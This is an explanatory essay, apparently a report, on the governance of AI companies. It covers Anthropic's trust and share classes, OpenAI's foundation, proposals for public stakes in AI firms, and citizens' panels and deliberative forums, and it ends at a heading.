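Anthropic created the trust in 2023. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the lawyers who drafted the trust, describes it as a group of experts in AI and ethics who would gain the power to elect most of the board over time. The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant at the time of the listing. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in 2026.

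The trustees appoint new ones by majority vote, after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. Terms last one year, and trustees can renew them without limit. Presumably the trustees can remove a colleague by declining to renew their term.

A board that chooses its own members can quickly become uniform. Any three of five trustees who agree can fill each vacancy with someone who thinks as they do. If they also control renewals, they can replace the other two within a year. Nobody outside the trust has to consent. Longer, staggered terms would slow such a group down and make it easier for a trustee to disagree with colleagues without losing the seat.

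Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, said this could help preserve the company's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). He called the whole arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

The trustees hold no equity and take no share of the profits, as Anthropic stressed when it announced Bernanke's appointment. They therefore avoid the conflicts of interest that fund managers can have, but they also have no financial reason to watch the company closely. Their supervision depends on a sense of duty and on how much time they can spare, and at least two of them run other organisations.

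### The argument for founder control

Anthropic says it wanted directors who could weigh the public interest when its decisions have effects far beyond the company. It calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. It also warned investors that the structure could lead to decisions that hurt the company's finances in the short or long term.

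The reasoning behind this is sound, though limited. If Anthropic delays a dangerous model, its shareholders bear the lost revenue, but most of the people who benefit own no shares. Shareholders might therefore vote for too little caution even if they were well informed and all of them voted. Directors who don't depend on shareholders for their seats might solve that problem.

This argument supports the trust better than it supports the founders' share. At the closing price on the second day of trading, $88.91, each founder's Class A shares were worth about $21 billion. Even a fifth of that is over $4 billion, so the founders have a large financial interest in growth, while the trustees have none. Ordinary shareholders couldn't have removed the trust's directors even without the founders' share. The founders' share adds the power to block unwelcome mergers and control of three more seats.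 These powers may well protect the mission while the founders remain committed to it, but outside shareholders can do nothing if the founders change their minds.

Once the Class F share lapses, Class A shareholders will decide general votes and fill the three seats. Turnout will matter again, and an organised minority or a few index funds could win these votes. But the Class T share has no expiry date, so the trust would keep its four seats.

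### Who can overrule the trust

Critics have complained both that the trust is too weak and that it answers to nobody. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. In June 2026, Fortune still described a "kill switch" that a supermajority of investors could use. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, concluded from the October filing that the founders could overrule the trust if the employees joined them. The employees' Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, and those votes disappear when the Class F share does.

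The trust exists to protect the public's interests, but members of the public can't vote out trustees they think have failed them, even if they buy Anthropic shares.

Founders and employees are poorly placed to supervise a body that is supposed to check the company they run, especially since most of them presumably own shares in it. Other arrangements would also have problems. If shareholders could dismiss the trustees, the trust could hardly resist shareholders. If Anthropic let everyone affected by its technology elect the trustees, it would face the same risks of fraud and national capture as ICANN.

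Allowing independent institutions to appoint two of the five trustees would be a modest improvement. Those two couldn't control the trust, but they could object from inside it, and the other three couldn't replace them. Publishing the rules would be even easier. On 7 October, the trust agreement was still secret, and so was a voting agreement that might constrain the trust's choice of directors. loops called on Anthropic to publish both, since it is hard to judge a check on a company without knowing who can remove it.

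### The OpenAI Foundation's stronger powers

OpenAI also has a body above its board that doesn't answer to shareholders. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation. Stokel-Walker reports that the foundation holds 26% of the equity and can appoint and remove every director, whereas Anthropic's trust elects four of seven.

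The foundation also has more explicit authority over products. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release, but the foundation's safety committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. Frazier had seen no explicit rule at Anthropic that gives such a decision to the board.

The foundation's independence is weaker in other respects. Many of its directors also sit on the company's board, and its 26% stake gives it a reason to want profits. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, said of the directors who serve on both boards that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". But the chair of the safety committee, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

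OpenAI's history also shows that a legal right to intervene may not be enough. Its board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and four days later he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. If the trust's directors dismissed Amodei, they could face a similar revolt. On thezvi's reading, Anthropic's employees would also have a formal way to fight the decision, provided the founders sided with them.

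The powers of OpenAI's foundation rest partly on a memorandum with California's attorney general. Because the attorney general is elected, Californians have an indirect say over whether OpenAI keeps to the memorandum. The public has no such say over Anthropic's trustees. But an attorney general can also agree to loosen the terms. One critic told Fortune he wouldn't be surprised to see OpenAI ask for that if its structure made it hard to go public at a good price.

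## Proposals for a public stake in AI companies, and who would cast its votes

A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on 18 June 2026 would give the American public half of every large AI company in the country. A seven-person commission would cast the public's votes. OpenAI, Anthropic and the White House have discussed much smaller stakes, mostly as a way to share income.

The bill, S. 4825, has little chance of passing soon. Fortune (2026) reported that Sanders named no cosponsors when he introduced it, and Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund, tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) called it unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress. At the end of August, the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) still described it as a proposal and noted that companies or their shareholders might challenge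 it as unconstitutional. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

### Half of every class of share

The U.S. Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, calls the transfer a tax, which a company would pay in newly issued shares. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to a public fund. Its existing shareholders would keep their shares but own half as much of the company. Whenever the company later issued shares, for example to employees, it would have to issue the same number to the fund, so the new shares would not reduce the public's half.

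The tax covers companies with more than $200 million in yearly receipts from AI data centres, AI computing hardware, advanced robotics or AI services. "AI services" means developing or selling models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, roughly the scale of the largest models of 2023. The bill would therefore tax chip makers as well as AI developers, and it could also tax a medium-sized maker of warehouse robots. A company with other businesses, such as Google, would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business, though splitting a large company usually takes far longer. The fund would then take half of the AI business only.

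The fund would get half of each class of shares, which would greatly weaken founders who rely on special voting shares. If Meta's AI business kept Meta's share structure, Zuckerberg's 60.8% of the votes would fall to 30.4%. Read literally, the bill would require Anthropic to give the fund a second Class F share and a second Class T share. If the two shares in each class split that class's powers equally, the founders' 61.3% of the general vote would fall to about 30.7%, and the fund would have 50%. The fund and Anthropic's trust would then have to agree on the directors whom the trust now elects alone.

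With exactly half the shares, the fund could win votes that need only a majority of the votes cast, because some shareholders always don't vote. If 80% of the other shares voted, the fund would have 50 of every 90 votes cast, or 55.6%. If every other shareholder voted against the fund, the result would be a tie, and a tied resolution normally fails. Only decisions that need a majority of all outstanding shares, such as most mergers, would require support from at least one other owner.

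### Seven commissioners with five goals

The president would appoint the seven commissioners from lists of names supplied by two congressional leaders, and the Senate would confirm them. The Senate majority leader would supply names for four seats: the chair and the members for labour, AI expertise, and public safety or national security. The Speaker of the House would supply names for the other three: the vice-chair, a member with experience of managing large funds, and a member with experience of privacy. At most four commissioners could belong to the same party.

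Commissioners serve for five years, and the president can remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. They may not own shares in AI companies, have worked for one in the previous two years, or take a job with one for five years afterwards.

The commission would vote all the fund's shares and choose its representatives on company boards. It would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The bill does not rank these goals, so the commission could defend either closing a data centre to help the environment or keeping it open to save several hundred jobs. Its representatives could pursue the five goals even if this reduced the company's profits, and other shareholders could not sue them for it.

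It is unclear how many board seats the commission would control. Before publishing the bill, Sanders promised in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that the government would have equal representation on each board. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026), which opposes the bill, says the number of representatives would be proportional to the government's stake. The bill itself goes further, telling the commission to elect as many directors as its shares allow. In a typical American board election, the candidates with the most votes win, so a fund with 55.6% of the votes cast could fill every seat.

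### From a citizen to a company vote

A citizen's influence on the commission would pass through six other steps before it reached a company.

| Step | Who acts | The citizen's part |
|---|---|---|
| Elect the president, senators and House members | Voters | Votes |
| Choose the majority leader and the Speaker | Majority-party senators; the House | None |
| Submit names for the seven seats | The majority leader and the Speaker | None |
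| Nominate a commissioner for each seat | The president | None |
| Confirm the nominees | The Senate | None |
| Decide how the fund votes | The commissioners | None |
| Vote the shares and sit on company boards | The commission and its representatives | Can read the record later |

Citizens can lobby officials at any stage, but they have a vote at only one of the seven steps. That vote also covers taxes, foreign policy and everything else a government does. Only voters in one state can vote for or against the Senate majority leader, and only voters in one district can vote for or against the Speaker of the House.

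Elections would also take a long time to change the commission. The bill doesn't stagger the first terms. If all seven commissioners took office in 2027, their terms would end in 2032. Voters who wanted a different commission in 2028 would have to wait four years unless a seat became vacant. Congress could change the law sooner, but the president could veto the change.

The commission would have to publish its votes at least every three months. It would also have to report each year on the actions of each commissioner who sits on an AI company's board, but another clause bars commissioners from sitting on those boards. Because of this drafting error, the yearly report as written would cover nobody, and the public would learn little about what the fund's actual representatives did on the boards.

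### What the fund could pay

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, estimates that paying out 5% of the fund each year would give every American more than $1,000. The arithmetic is correct, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion and the country has about 340 million people. Reason's headline wrongly gives this as a monthly sum, which would use up more than half of the fund in a year. Even an annual payment of $1,000 per person would leave almost nothing from the $350 billion for the health care, education and housing that the bill lists as other uses of the money.

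The source of the cash is less clear. The bill authorises Congress to appropriate up to 5% of the fund's value each year, but no such payment may force the fund to sell shares. To pay out the full 5% without selling any, the fund would need $350 billion a year in dividends from the companies. The companies would pay the same dividend on everyone else's shares, bringing the total to $700 billion a year. For comparison, the Congressional Research Service puts all AI-related investment in the United States in 2026 at close to $600 billion.

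The commission could use its votes to demand large dividends, which would leave companies less to spend on new models. Sanders might accept that, since he wants the public to be able to slow AI down. If the commission instead wanted the fund's value to grow fast, it would have to pay citizens much less for years.

### Smaller stakes, mostly without votes

In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in the growth AI produces. The fund could invest in AI companies and in businesses that adopt the technology, and policymakers and the companies would work out how to finance it. The passage quoted in *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* (Thubron, 2026) offers citizens a return but does not mention votes.

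Altman later suggested putting 5% stakes in AI companies into a fund like Alaska's. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, its 5% would be worth about $43 billion, according to *America's New AI and Quantum Tech Strategy*. That is roughly $125 per American, and a 5% annual payout would be about $6 each. The stake might be worth more to OpenAI as a source of goodwill. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* mentions theories that Altman wants to befriend President Trump or win government contracts.

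Trump has talked of giving "pieces" of AI companies to the public, but his officials disagree about how. According to a Semafor report cited by Fortune, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favours a sovereign fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would put the equity into Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children created by a 2025 law. These accounts can currently hold only index funds, whose managers vote the funds' shares. By July the White House had released no details.

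Two earlier deals gave the US government very different rights. In 2025 it took nearly 10% of Intel without board seats and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. IANS's *US bill seeks 50% stake in AI companies* (2026) lists another precedent, the government's "golden share" in US Steel, which lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters but carries no share of the profits.

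Anthropic announced its own fund in October 2026, committing 5% of its shares, subject to stockholders' approval. Sultan and Shah reported in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* that Anthropic would own the fund outright, and that its board could add another 2% of the shares for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. The fund could support non-profits, make payments to particular groups or help workers affected by AI. The fund's shares carry no general voting rights, and citizens have no right to the income because the fund chooses who benefits.

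Elon Musk's pledge of a SpaceX share for each American child would make the children direct owners, though an adult usually controls a child's shares and casts the votes. Because Musk has extra votes at SpaceX, millions of families voting together would still have little influence.

| Proposal | Size of stake | Who gets the income | Who gets the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders bill | 50% | The public, if Congress appropriates it | The commission |
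| OpenAI's wealth fund | Not set | Every citizen | Not assigned |
| 5% from each company | 5% | The public, through a fund like Alaska's | Not assigned |
| Anthropic's fund | 5%, possibly more | Recipients the fund chooses | Nobody |
| SpaceX shares for children | One share per child | The child | Probably a parent, until the child grows up |

### How much weight each design gives the public

Neither OpenAI's plan nor the 5% idea settles who votes, so a government that adopted one would have to choose. It could have a commission vote the shares, leave them unvoted, let each citizen vote or delegate, or have a panel chosen by lot instruct the fund. The table shows the public's share of the votes cast at a company where holders of 80% of the other shares vote. It assumes 2.8% of citizens would use their votes, which is the participation rate in Vanguard's funds.

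| Who votes the public's shares | With a 50% stake | With a 5% stake |
|---|---|---|
| A commission | 55.6% | 6.2% |
| Nobody | 0% | 0% |
| Citizens individually | 3.4% | 0.2% |
| A panel that instructs the fund | 55.6% | 6.2% |

Citizens' individual votes would also partly cancel each other out. With a 50% stake, whoever controls the fund's votes would control the company. With 5%, the fund would have to persuade other shareholders, but its votes could decide a close contest.

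### A professional manager: Norway

Norway's Government Pension Fund Global, built from oil revenue, is worth more than $2 trillion. Norwegians don't vote on how it uses its shares. The finance ministry sets the fund's mandate under parliament's supervision, and a division of the central bank manages the investments and votes at company meetings. The division follows published guidelines, and the managers who know the largest holdings help decide how to vote those shares. Since 2021 the fund has published its votes five days before each meeting, with a reason whenever it opposes the board.

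Norwegian citizens have about as little direct say in company votes as Americans would have under the Sanders bill. The Norwegian system is less risky mainly because the fund's stakes are small. The fund is not allowed to hold more than 10% of the voting shares in a listed company, and it usually owns between 1% and 2%. In November 2025 it voted its stake of just over 1% in Tesla against Musk's pay package, but the package passed. The fund invests only abroad and aims for financial returns, so it rarely has to choose between profits and jobs at home.

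The fund is an example of sharing national wealth, as Sanders says, but it is a poor guide to how a commission with half the votes at OpenAI and five competing goals would behave. The commission could easily copy the fund's practice of publishing its votes before meetings, though. Under the bill, the public might not learn of a vote until three months later, too late to argue against it.

### Dividends without votes: Alaska

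Alaska's Permanent Fund has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. Trustees appointed by the governor manage the investments, and residents have no say in how the fund votes its shares. Many Alaskans still care a great deal about the dividend. In a 1999 advisory vote, about 83% of voters rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on state government.

Alaskans' dividends still depend on politicians. The governor cut the dividend roughly in half in 2016, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that the legislature must approve the money for each payment. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025, according to the findings in the Sanders bill. The bill's summary, also titled *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, gives the Alaska fund's assets as over $89 billion. Alaska has about 740,000 residents, so the 2025 dividends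 totaled less than 1% of the fund's assets. The Sanders bill also requires an appropriation, and Congress would face the same temptation to spend the money on something else.

An American fund without votes would let citizens share in the profits without putting politicians on company boards. Kalash's proposal for a ring-fenced fund with limited voting rights comes close to this. But a fund without votes would leave control with existing owners. If it took half of Meta's AI business in non-voting shares, Zuckerberg would keep his 60.8% of the votes while owning half as much.

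The shares would have to be non-voting from the start. If a fund held half of a company's ordinary shares and didn't vote them, the company couldn't approve a merger that needed more than 50% of all outstanding shares, even if every other shareholder wanted it. Many meetings would also miss their quorum. With a 5% stake, these problems would be minor.

### Votes for every citizen: Czech vouchers

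Dividing the fund's votes equally among citizens would come closest to direct participation. Under the Sanders bill, each American's portion of the shares would be worth about $20,000, enough for people to care if a company were badly run. But most would probably still ignore the ballot or delegate their votes.

Czechoslovakia tried mass ownership in 1992. Any adult citizen could pay about 1,000 crowns, roughly a quarter of the average monthly wage, for a book of vouchers and use it to bid for shares in state companies. Private investment funds offered to bid on citizens' behalf. Czech citizens gave these funds about 72% of their voucher points in the first wave and about 64% in a second wave after the country split. Viktor Kožený's Harvard funds, which had no connection with the university, attracted hundreds of thousands of people by promising them ten times their money after a year and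 a day.

The people who handed over their vouchers had little control over what happened next. Several of the largest funds belonged to banks that lent to the same companies, and the state still owned large parts of those banks. Some managers stripped companies by selling their assets cheaply to businesses the managers controlled, a practice that became known as tunnelling. In 1996 some funds became ordinary holding companies to escape the rules for funds. The Czech Republic had no independent securities commission until 1998. In 2010 a Prague court convicted Kožený of fraud in his absence, after he had lived in the Bahamas for years.

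A public AI fund could prevent the worst of this by keeping the shares and lending delegates only the votes. Delegates could not sell the public's property, although a delegate with enough votes could still elect directors who gave contracts to the delegate's friends. Citizens would also need to be able to withdraw their votes at any time. Czech investors who wanted to leave a fund usually had to sell their shares in it, often for much less than the assets behind them were worth.

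The fund would also need a default for people who neither voted nor delegated. If it cast its whole block as the majority of participants wished, and 2.8% of citizens participated, just over 1.4% of citizens could direct half the votes at every large AI company. An industry association or a popular podcaster could recruit that many people.

### A panel that instructs the fund

A panel chosen by lot could avoid both low turnout and scattered votes. Suppose 150 citizens met for several weekends a year, heard from the companies and their critics, and wrote a voting policy the fund had to follow. They could also decide the most important votes themselves. Each member would have one vote in 150, so studying the question would be worth the effort. Experience with citizens' panels suggests that ordinary people can handle technical subjects if they get enough time and balanced advice.

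A panel could manage the workload. If 20 companies each put ten items to a vote every year, it would cast 200 votes, most of them routine, compared with Vanguard's 170,000. Secret information would be a greater problem, because the panel could not discuss an unreleased model's weaknesses in public and its members might be tempted to trade on what they heard. Whoever chose the experts and wrote the briefing papers could also steer the result.

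Most citizens would still have no part in the decision, since each of about 270 million adults would have roughly one chance in 1.8 million of joining a given panel. For a stake of around 5%, this design still looks better than the other three. The fund would vote as a block, nobody could buy or inherit control of it, and a mistaken panel could not take over a company. With a 50% stake, the same panel would choose entire boards, and a few weekends of study would be far too little preparation for that.

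### Political capture

Critics fear that any public fund would serve whoever is in power. Clinton Donnelly, who runs a cryptocurrency company, warned that Sanders's fund could become a slush fund. This is somewhat unfair about spending, because the commission couldn't distribute money without Congress. Political control of the fund's votes is a more serious danger. A party that held the presidency and both houses could supply the names, nominate the commissioners and confirm them. A commission that depended on that party could press a company to hire the party's allies or to change how its chatbot discussed the president.

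The limit of four commissioners per party would help, but four of the seven votes are enough to win every time, and the other three commissioners could be independents who usually agree with them. The bill also sets no minimum length for the lists, so a congressional leader could submit a single name. The rule against arbitrary removal may not protect commissioners either. In May 2025 the Supreme Court allowed Trump to dismiss members of two federal boards with similar protection while their lawsuits continued.

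Even Norway's fund is exposed to politics. In November 2025 the Norwegian parliament suspended the fund's ethical exclusions pending a review, partly out of concern that they might force it to sell large American technology companies. But parliament did so openly, and the fund kept voting its shares. Staggered terms, lists with several names and seats for the opposition's nominees would make an American commission harder to capture. Keeping its stakes small would help more, because whoever captured the commission would gain less influence over the companies.

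### The state as owner and regulator

A government that owns part of an AI company profits from the company's growth, but it also writes the rules that may slow that growth. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculated that a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, and noted that this would give the government a reason to help the company expand. Under the Sanders bill, the incentive would be far larger. If a safety law reduced the value of AI companies by 10%, the fund would lose $700 billion, or about $2,000 per American. Citizens who expected yearly payments might oppose the law too.

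*AI Brought to You by the Feds*, from the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, argues that a government with shares in the dominant companies would also protect them from new competitors. The Sanders bill forbids using the fund to rescue a failing AI company, but it can't stop a regulator from being lenient with companies the public partly owns.

Supporters can reply that the government already profits when companies do, through the 21% corporate tax, and still regulates them. The commission would be separate from the agencies that write safety rules, and its goals would include safety but not maximum profit. These are fair points, but the fund would own half of particular companies, whereas the tax applies to every profitable one. Norway largely avoids this conflict of interest by investing abroad. An American fund for American AI companies couldn't do that, so the best protection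 would be a small stake and regulators who have no part in managing it.

### One owner on rival boards

The same commission would put representatives on the boards of companies that compete with one another. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* objects that these representatives would all pursue the same agenda. Section 8 of the Clayton Act, an antitrust law, generally bars one person from serving as a director of two competitors. The Sanders bill forbids the commission from voting in ways that coordinate competitors' conduct, but the think tank doubts that anyone could enforce this when every representative has the same goals.

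Index fund managers already own large parts of rival companies, so common ownership would not be new. But they don't appoint half the board, and they aren't instructed to promote the same five goals at every company.

The ban on coordination could also defeat one of the bill's main purposes. If the commission thought a new kind of model was too dangerous to release and voted to delay it at every company, it would be coordinating competitors' release dates, which the bill seems to forbid. If it delayed the model at only one company, the others could release theirs and take that company's customers. A better rule would ban coordination on prices, wages and customers but allow joint safety measures that the commission explains in public. Congress could also pass a law requiring the same delay at every company, including those too small for the fund to own.

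### Building public AI instead

Governments could instead build their own AI systems, so nobody would have to take half of a company from its shareholders or decide how to vote at its meetings. Two Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre released an open language model, Apertus, in September 2025. A public developer can publish its data and methods, and a parliament can question its managers.

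Public AI models would be expensive to build. According to the Congressional Research Service, four American technology companies spent about $420 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, while Britain's fund for domestic AI start-ups, launched in 2026, has £500 million. Public models don't need to match the most advanced private ones to be useful in schools or hospitals, and they would give people an alternative if private companies behaved badly. But they would not give the public any say over what those companies build. For that, a government needs either laws that bind every developer or voting shares in the companies.

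## Panels chosen by lot

Random selection, also called sortition, gives a decision to a small group drawn by lot from everyone entitled to take part. Everyone has the same chance of being chosen, but only those chosen study the question and decide it. Courts pick juries in much the same way. Governments have convened panels of ordinary citizens, usually called citizens' assemblies, on subjects such as abortion and climate policy, and since 2022 a few technology companies and pension funds have also tried the method.

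Panel members have more reason than ordinary voters to study the question, because one vote among 150 is far more likely to decide the result than one among a million. Organisers can also afford to pay 150 people for their time.

### How a panel works

The best-documented panel of owners met in 2024 at Pensioenfonds Detailhandel, a Dutch pension fund for shop workers. The fund has more than a million members, who cannot move their pensions elsewhere if they dislike how it invests. *Investor Democracy* (Bauer, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes how the fund asked some members what to do about responsible investing.

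Organisers first invite a large random sample, then draw the panel from those who volunteer. The Dutch fund sent 20,000 invitations and offered €360, travel costs and childcare. The second draw is stratified, meaning organisers sort the volunteers into groups and fill a quota from each. If 30% of a fund's members are under 30, a panel of 50 needs 15 of them, even if only a tenth of the volunteers are that young. The Dutch organisers matched their panel to the membership on age, gender, income, ethnicity and location. They also matched it to the Dutch population on whether people put the environment or economic growth first.

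The panel met in Utrecht for three full days. On the first day, speakers explained pensions and sustainable investing, and the members voted on which of fourteen further topics they wanted to hear about. On the second, they sat at small tables and questioned experts on the seven most popular topics. Outside academics had helped choose the speakers, and professional moderators led the discussions. On the third, the members drafted recommendations in small groups and voted on them in private. They sent 49 to the fund's board, which accepted some, rejected others with an explanation, and put one to a vote of the whole membership.

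### Why a small sample can be enough

Suppose a large population is evenly divided on a question, and n people drawn at random answer it. In 95% of such samples, the result falls within

0.98/√n

of the true figure. The size of the population does not appear in the formula. A random sample of 1,000 has a margin of about 3 percentage points whether it comes from a cooperative of 100,000 members or a country of 300 million, because each draw is equally likely to produce a supporter in both.

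| People drawn at random | Margin, percentage points |
|---|---|
| 50 | 14 |
| 150 | 8 |
| 500 | 4.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 |

A vote open to everyone isn't guaranteed to reflect the population's views, however many people take part. For the 668,872 people who voted on Facebook's rules in December 2012, the margin-of-error formula would give about a tenth of a percentage point. But the formula covers only the chance error in random selection, and those voters chose to take part. If a population is evenly divided and supporters are twice as likely to vote as opponents, the result will show about 67% support whether a thousand people vote or ten million.

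### Most people decline

The Dutch fund invited 20,000 people, of whom only 154 (0.8%) volunteered. The organisers chose 53 of the volunteers, and 49 came. Although the organisers selected the panel carefully, they could choose only from members who wanted to attend, so the first stage reintroduced self-selection.

Other organisers plan for refusals on a similar scale. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026), a proposal for panels on the use of personal data, gives 10,000 to 30,000 as the usual number of invitations for assemblies of about 100 people. People also leave after accepting. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) compares dropout rates at 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada, where young people, racial minorities and people with the least education left at disproportionately high rates. Organisers can keep reserves to replace them.

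Quotas correct the differences that organisers measure. On those measures, the Dutch panel matched the wider membership well. It differed noticeably only in one region's share of seats and in its members' earnings, which were €379 a month lower on average. But if people who care about the environment are twice as likely to volunteer in every age group, a quota for age will not stop them from being overrepresented.

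Hart, Landemore and Zingales (2026), in *How to Implement Shareholder Democracy*, call self-selection "the weakest point" of such panels. They suggest letting the panel choose its subjects after the draw, so that environmentalists cannot volunteer for an environmental panel. A fund can also survey all its investors beforehand and match the panel to their opinions. According to the Wheeler Institute's *Democratising Corporate Governance*, critics at a debate on the idea worried that a busy single parent would still stay away. Landemore answered that pay and random selection reduce this risk, and that parliaments are far less representative. She is right about parliaments, but the Dutch fund offered pay and childcare and still heard from fewer than one person in a hundred.

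### What changed at the Dutch fund

Before the first session, 24% of the panel wanted the fund to expand sustainable investing and 67% had no opinion. Afterwards, 63% wanted expansion and 16% had no opinion. Most people who arrived with a view kept it.

The share of participants willing to give up some of their pension for sustainability fell only slightly, from 55.8% to 53.5%, but their reasons changed more. The share who wanted the fund to follow a moral principle whatever its effect fell from 34.9% to 9.3%, while the share who cared about the effect rose from 20.9% to 44.2%. Only 43 people completed the final survey, so each accounts for more than two percentage points.

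One recommendation concerned impact investing, which here means lending to unlisted companies for projects with a social or environmental aim. A narrow majority of the panel, 52.4%, wanted to raise it from 1% of the fund to 10%. Because this could lower everyone's pension, the board held a binding vote among members. Of the 13,619 who took part and had an opinion, about 48% chose to expand impact investing, 39% to keep it at the current level and 16% to end it. (The published shares add to slightly more than 100%.) The board committed to raising these investments from €300 million to €1.2 billion, or about 4% of the fund.

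In a survey at the end of the third day, 85% of the panel favoured expansion, compared with 48% in the wider vote. Bauer and colleagues credit discussion with bringing left and right together. But self-selection may explain part of the gap. On the first morning, only about fourteen panel members had an opinion on sustainable investing, and about ten of them already wanted more of it.

The vote also included an experiment. Voters who were told that the panel had made its recommendation after three days of study were 8.6 percentage points more likely to support expansion. Support rose by 7.6 points among those who heard the same recommendation described only as the view of fellow members, a statistically indistinguishable effect. Voters apparently listened to the panel because its members were like them, and gave little extra weight to the time it had spent studying the issue.

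### Forums on AI

AI companies have mostly used a different method, the deliberative poll. Researchers survey a sample of the public, give participants balanced briefing material, arrange small-group discussions and sessions with experts, and then survey them again. The organisers set the questions, and participants usually don't write their own recommendations.

In October 2023, Meta held an early forum where 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed and voted on principles for how generative AI should deal with users. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) reported the results for Stanford University in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*. According to Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI*, participants in this forum and a later one were open to many uses of chatbots as long as companies kept them properly informed. Meta had no obligation to act on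 the participants' views.

In the same year, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution, the list of principles that Anthropic uses in training its models. The participants proposed statements and voted on them online without meeting, so the exercise did not measure how discussion changes opinions. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the result and later chose one principle from it, on disability rights, to add to the constitution of its commercial models.

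The largest joint effort so far took place in November 2025. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a forum with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. In it, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for a user. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. During discussion they became more open to these uses if the companies added safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before an agent completes an action. They also wanted agents to ask about cultural preferences instead of guessing them from a user's location or language.

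None of the six companies publicly committed to changing a product. Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, said that the discussions underlined the importance of what the company already focused on. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* accurately calls the exercise "public consultation". Its guiding questions were about how people should use agents and where they saw the most value in them, on the assumption that the companies would release the agents. Companies can easily welcome requests for an approval button, but a finding that they should delay a profitable product would have been a harder test. Stanford plans another forum in 2026 with more companies.

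Stanford also ran a poll on regulation in October 2025, using Colorado's law on automated decisions in areas such as employment, healthcare and housing. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports 202 participants nationally and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67 who did not take part. Comparing the groups helps to separate the effect of discussion from the effect of news events. Even a perfectly random sample as small as Colorado's would have a margin of error of nearly 14 percentage points. No legislature had agreed to follow the results.

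### Assemblies of shareholders

Hart and colleagues want index funds to use panels in place of the voting choice programmes that most savers ignore. Each autumn a fund would choose 150 investors by lot to write guidelines for the following year's votes on environmental, social and political questions. One guideline might be to support any proposal that would cut carbon emissions for less than $100 a ton.

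Investors would receive lottery tickets in proportion to their money. If a million people had $20,000 each in a fund and another million had $10,000 each, the richer group would fill 100 of the 150 seats. Each member would have one vote. The assembly would choose its subjects over a first weekend. A committee of its members would then pick the experts, and the assembly would make its decisions at a second weekend about a month later.

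A sample of 150 investors can give the wrong answer by chance. A position that 49% of investors support would win a simple majority in about 37% of assemblies. Hart and colleagues therefore require 60%, which reduces this risk to less than 0.5%. (They give 34.3% and 0.1%, slightly below the binomial results.) But the higher threshold also blocks changes that most investors want, a drawback Hart and colleagues deliberately leave out. If 55% of investors support a change, it reaches 60% in only about one assembly in ten, and the manager's existing policy stays in place in the rest.

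Cost is not an obstacle to using these panels. Hart and colleagues estimate it at about $1.1 million a year. Spread across the $1.2 trillion in Vanguard funds that track the S&P 500, that is less than one cent a year for someone with $10,000 invested. By comparison, they estimate that BlackRock's voting team of roughly 70 people costs at least $10 million.

The assembly would in effect set the default for silent investors, who at Vanguard hold about 97% of the money. Companies would therefore have a strong reason to lobby its 150 members. Hart and colleagues would keep the members' names secret until the assembly had finished and restrict any bankers or lawyers among them from working for companies with a strong interest in the result. They also point out that members would have no career in the role to protect. These precautions seem adequate for a panel that meets for two weekends, particularly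 since proxy advisers already have conflicts of interest. At first, the fund could overrule the assembly but would have to publish detailed reasons.

### A global assembly for AI

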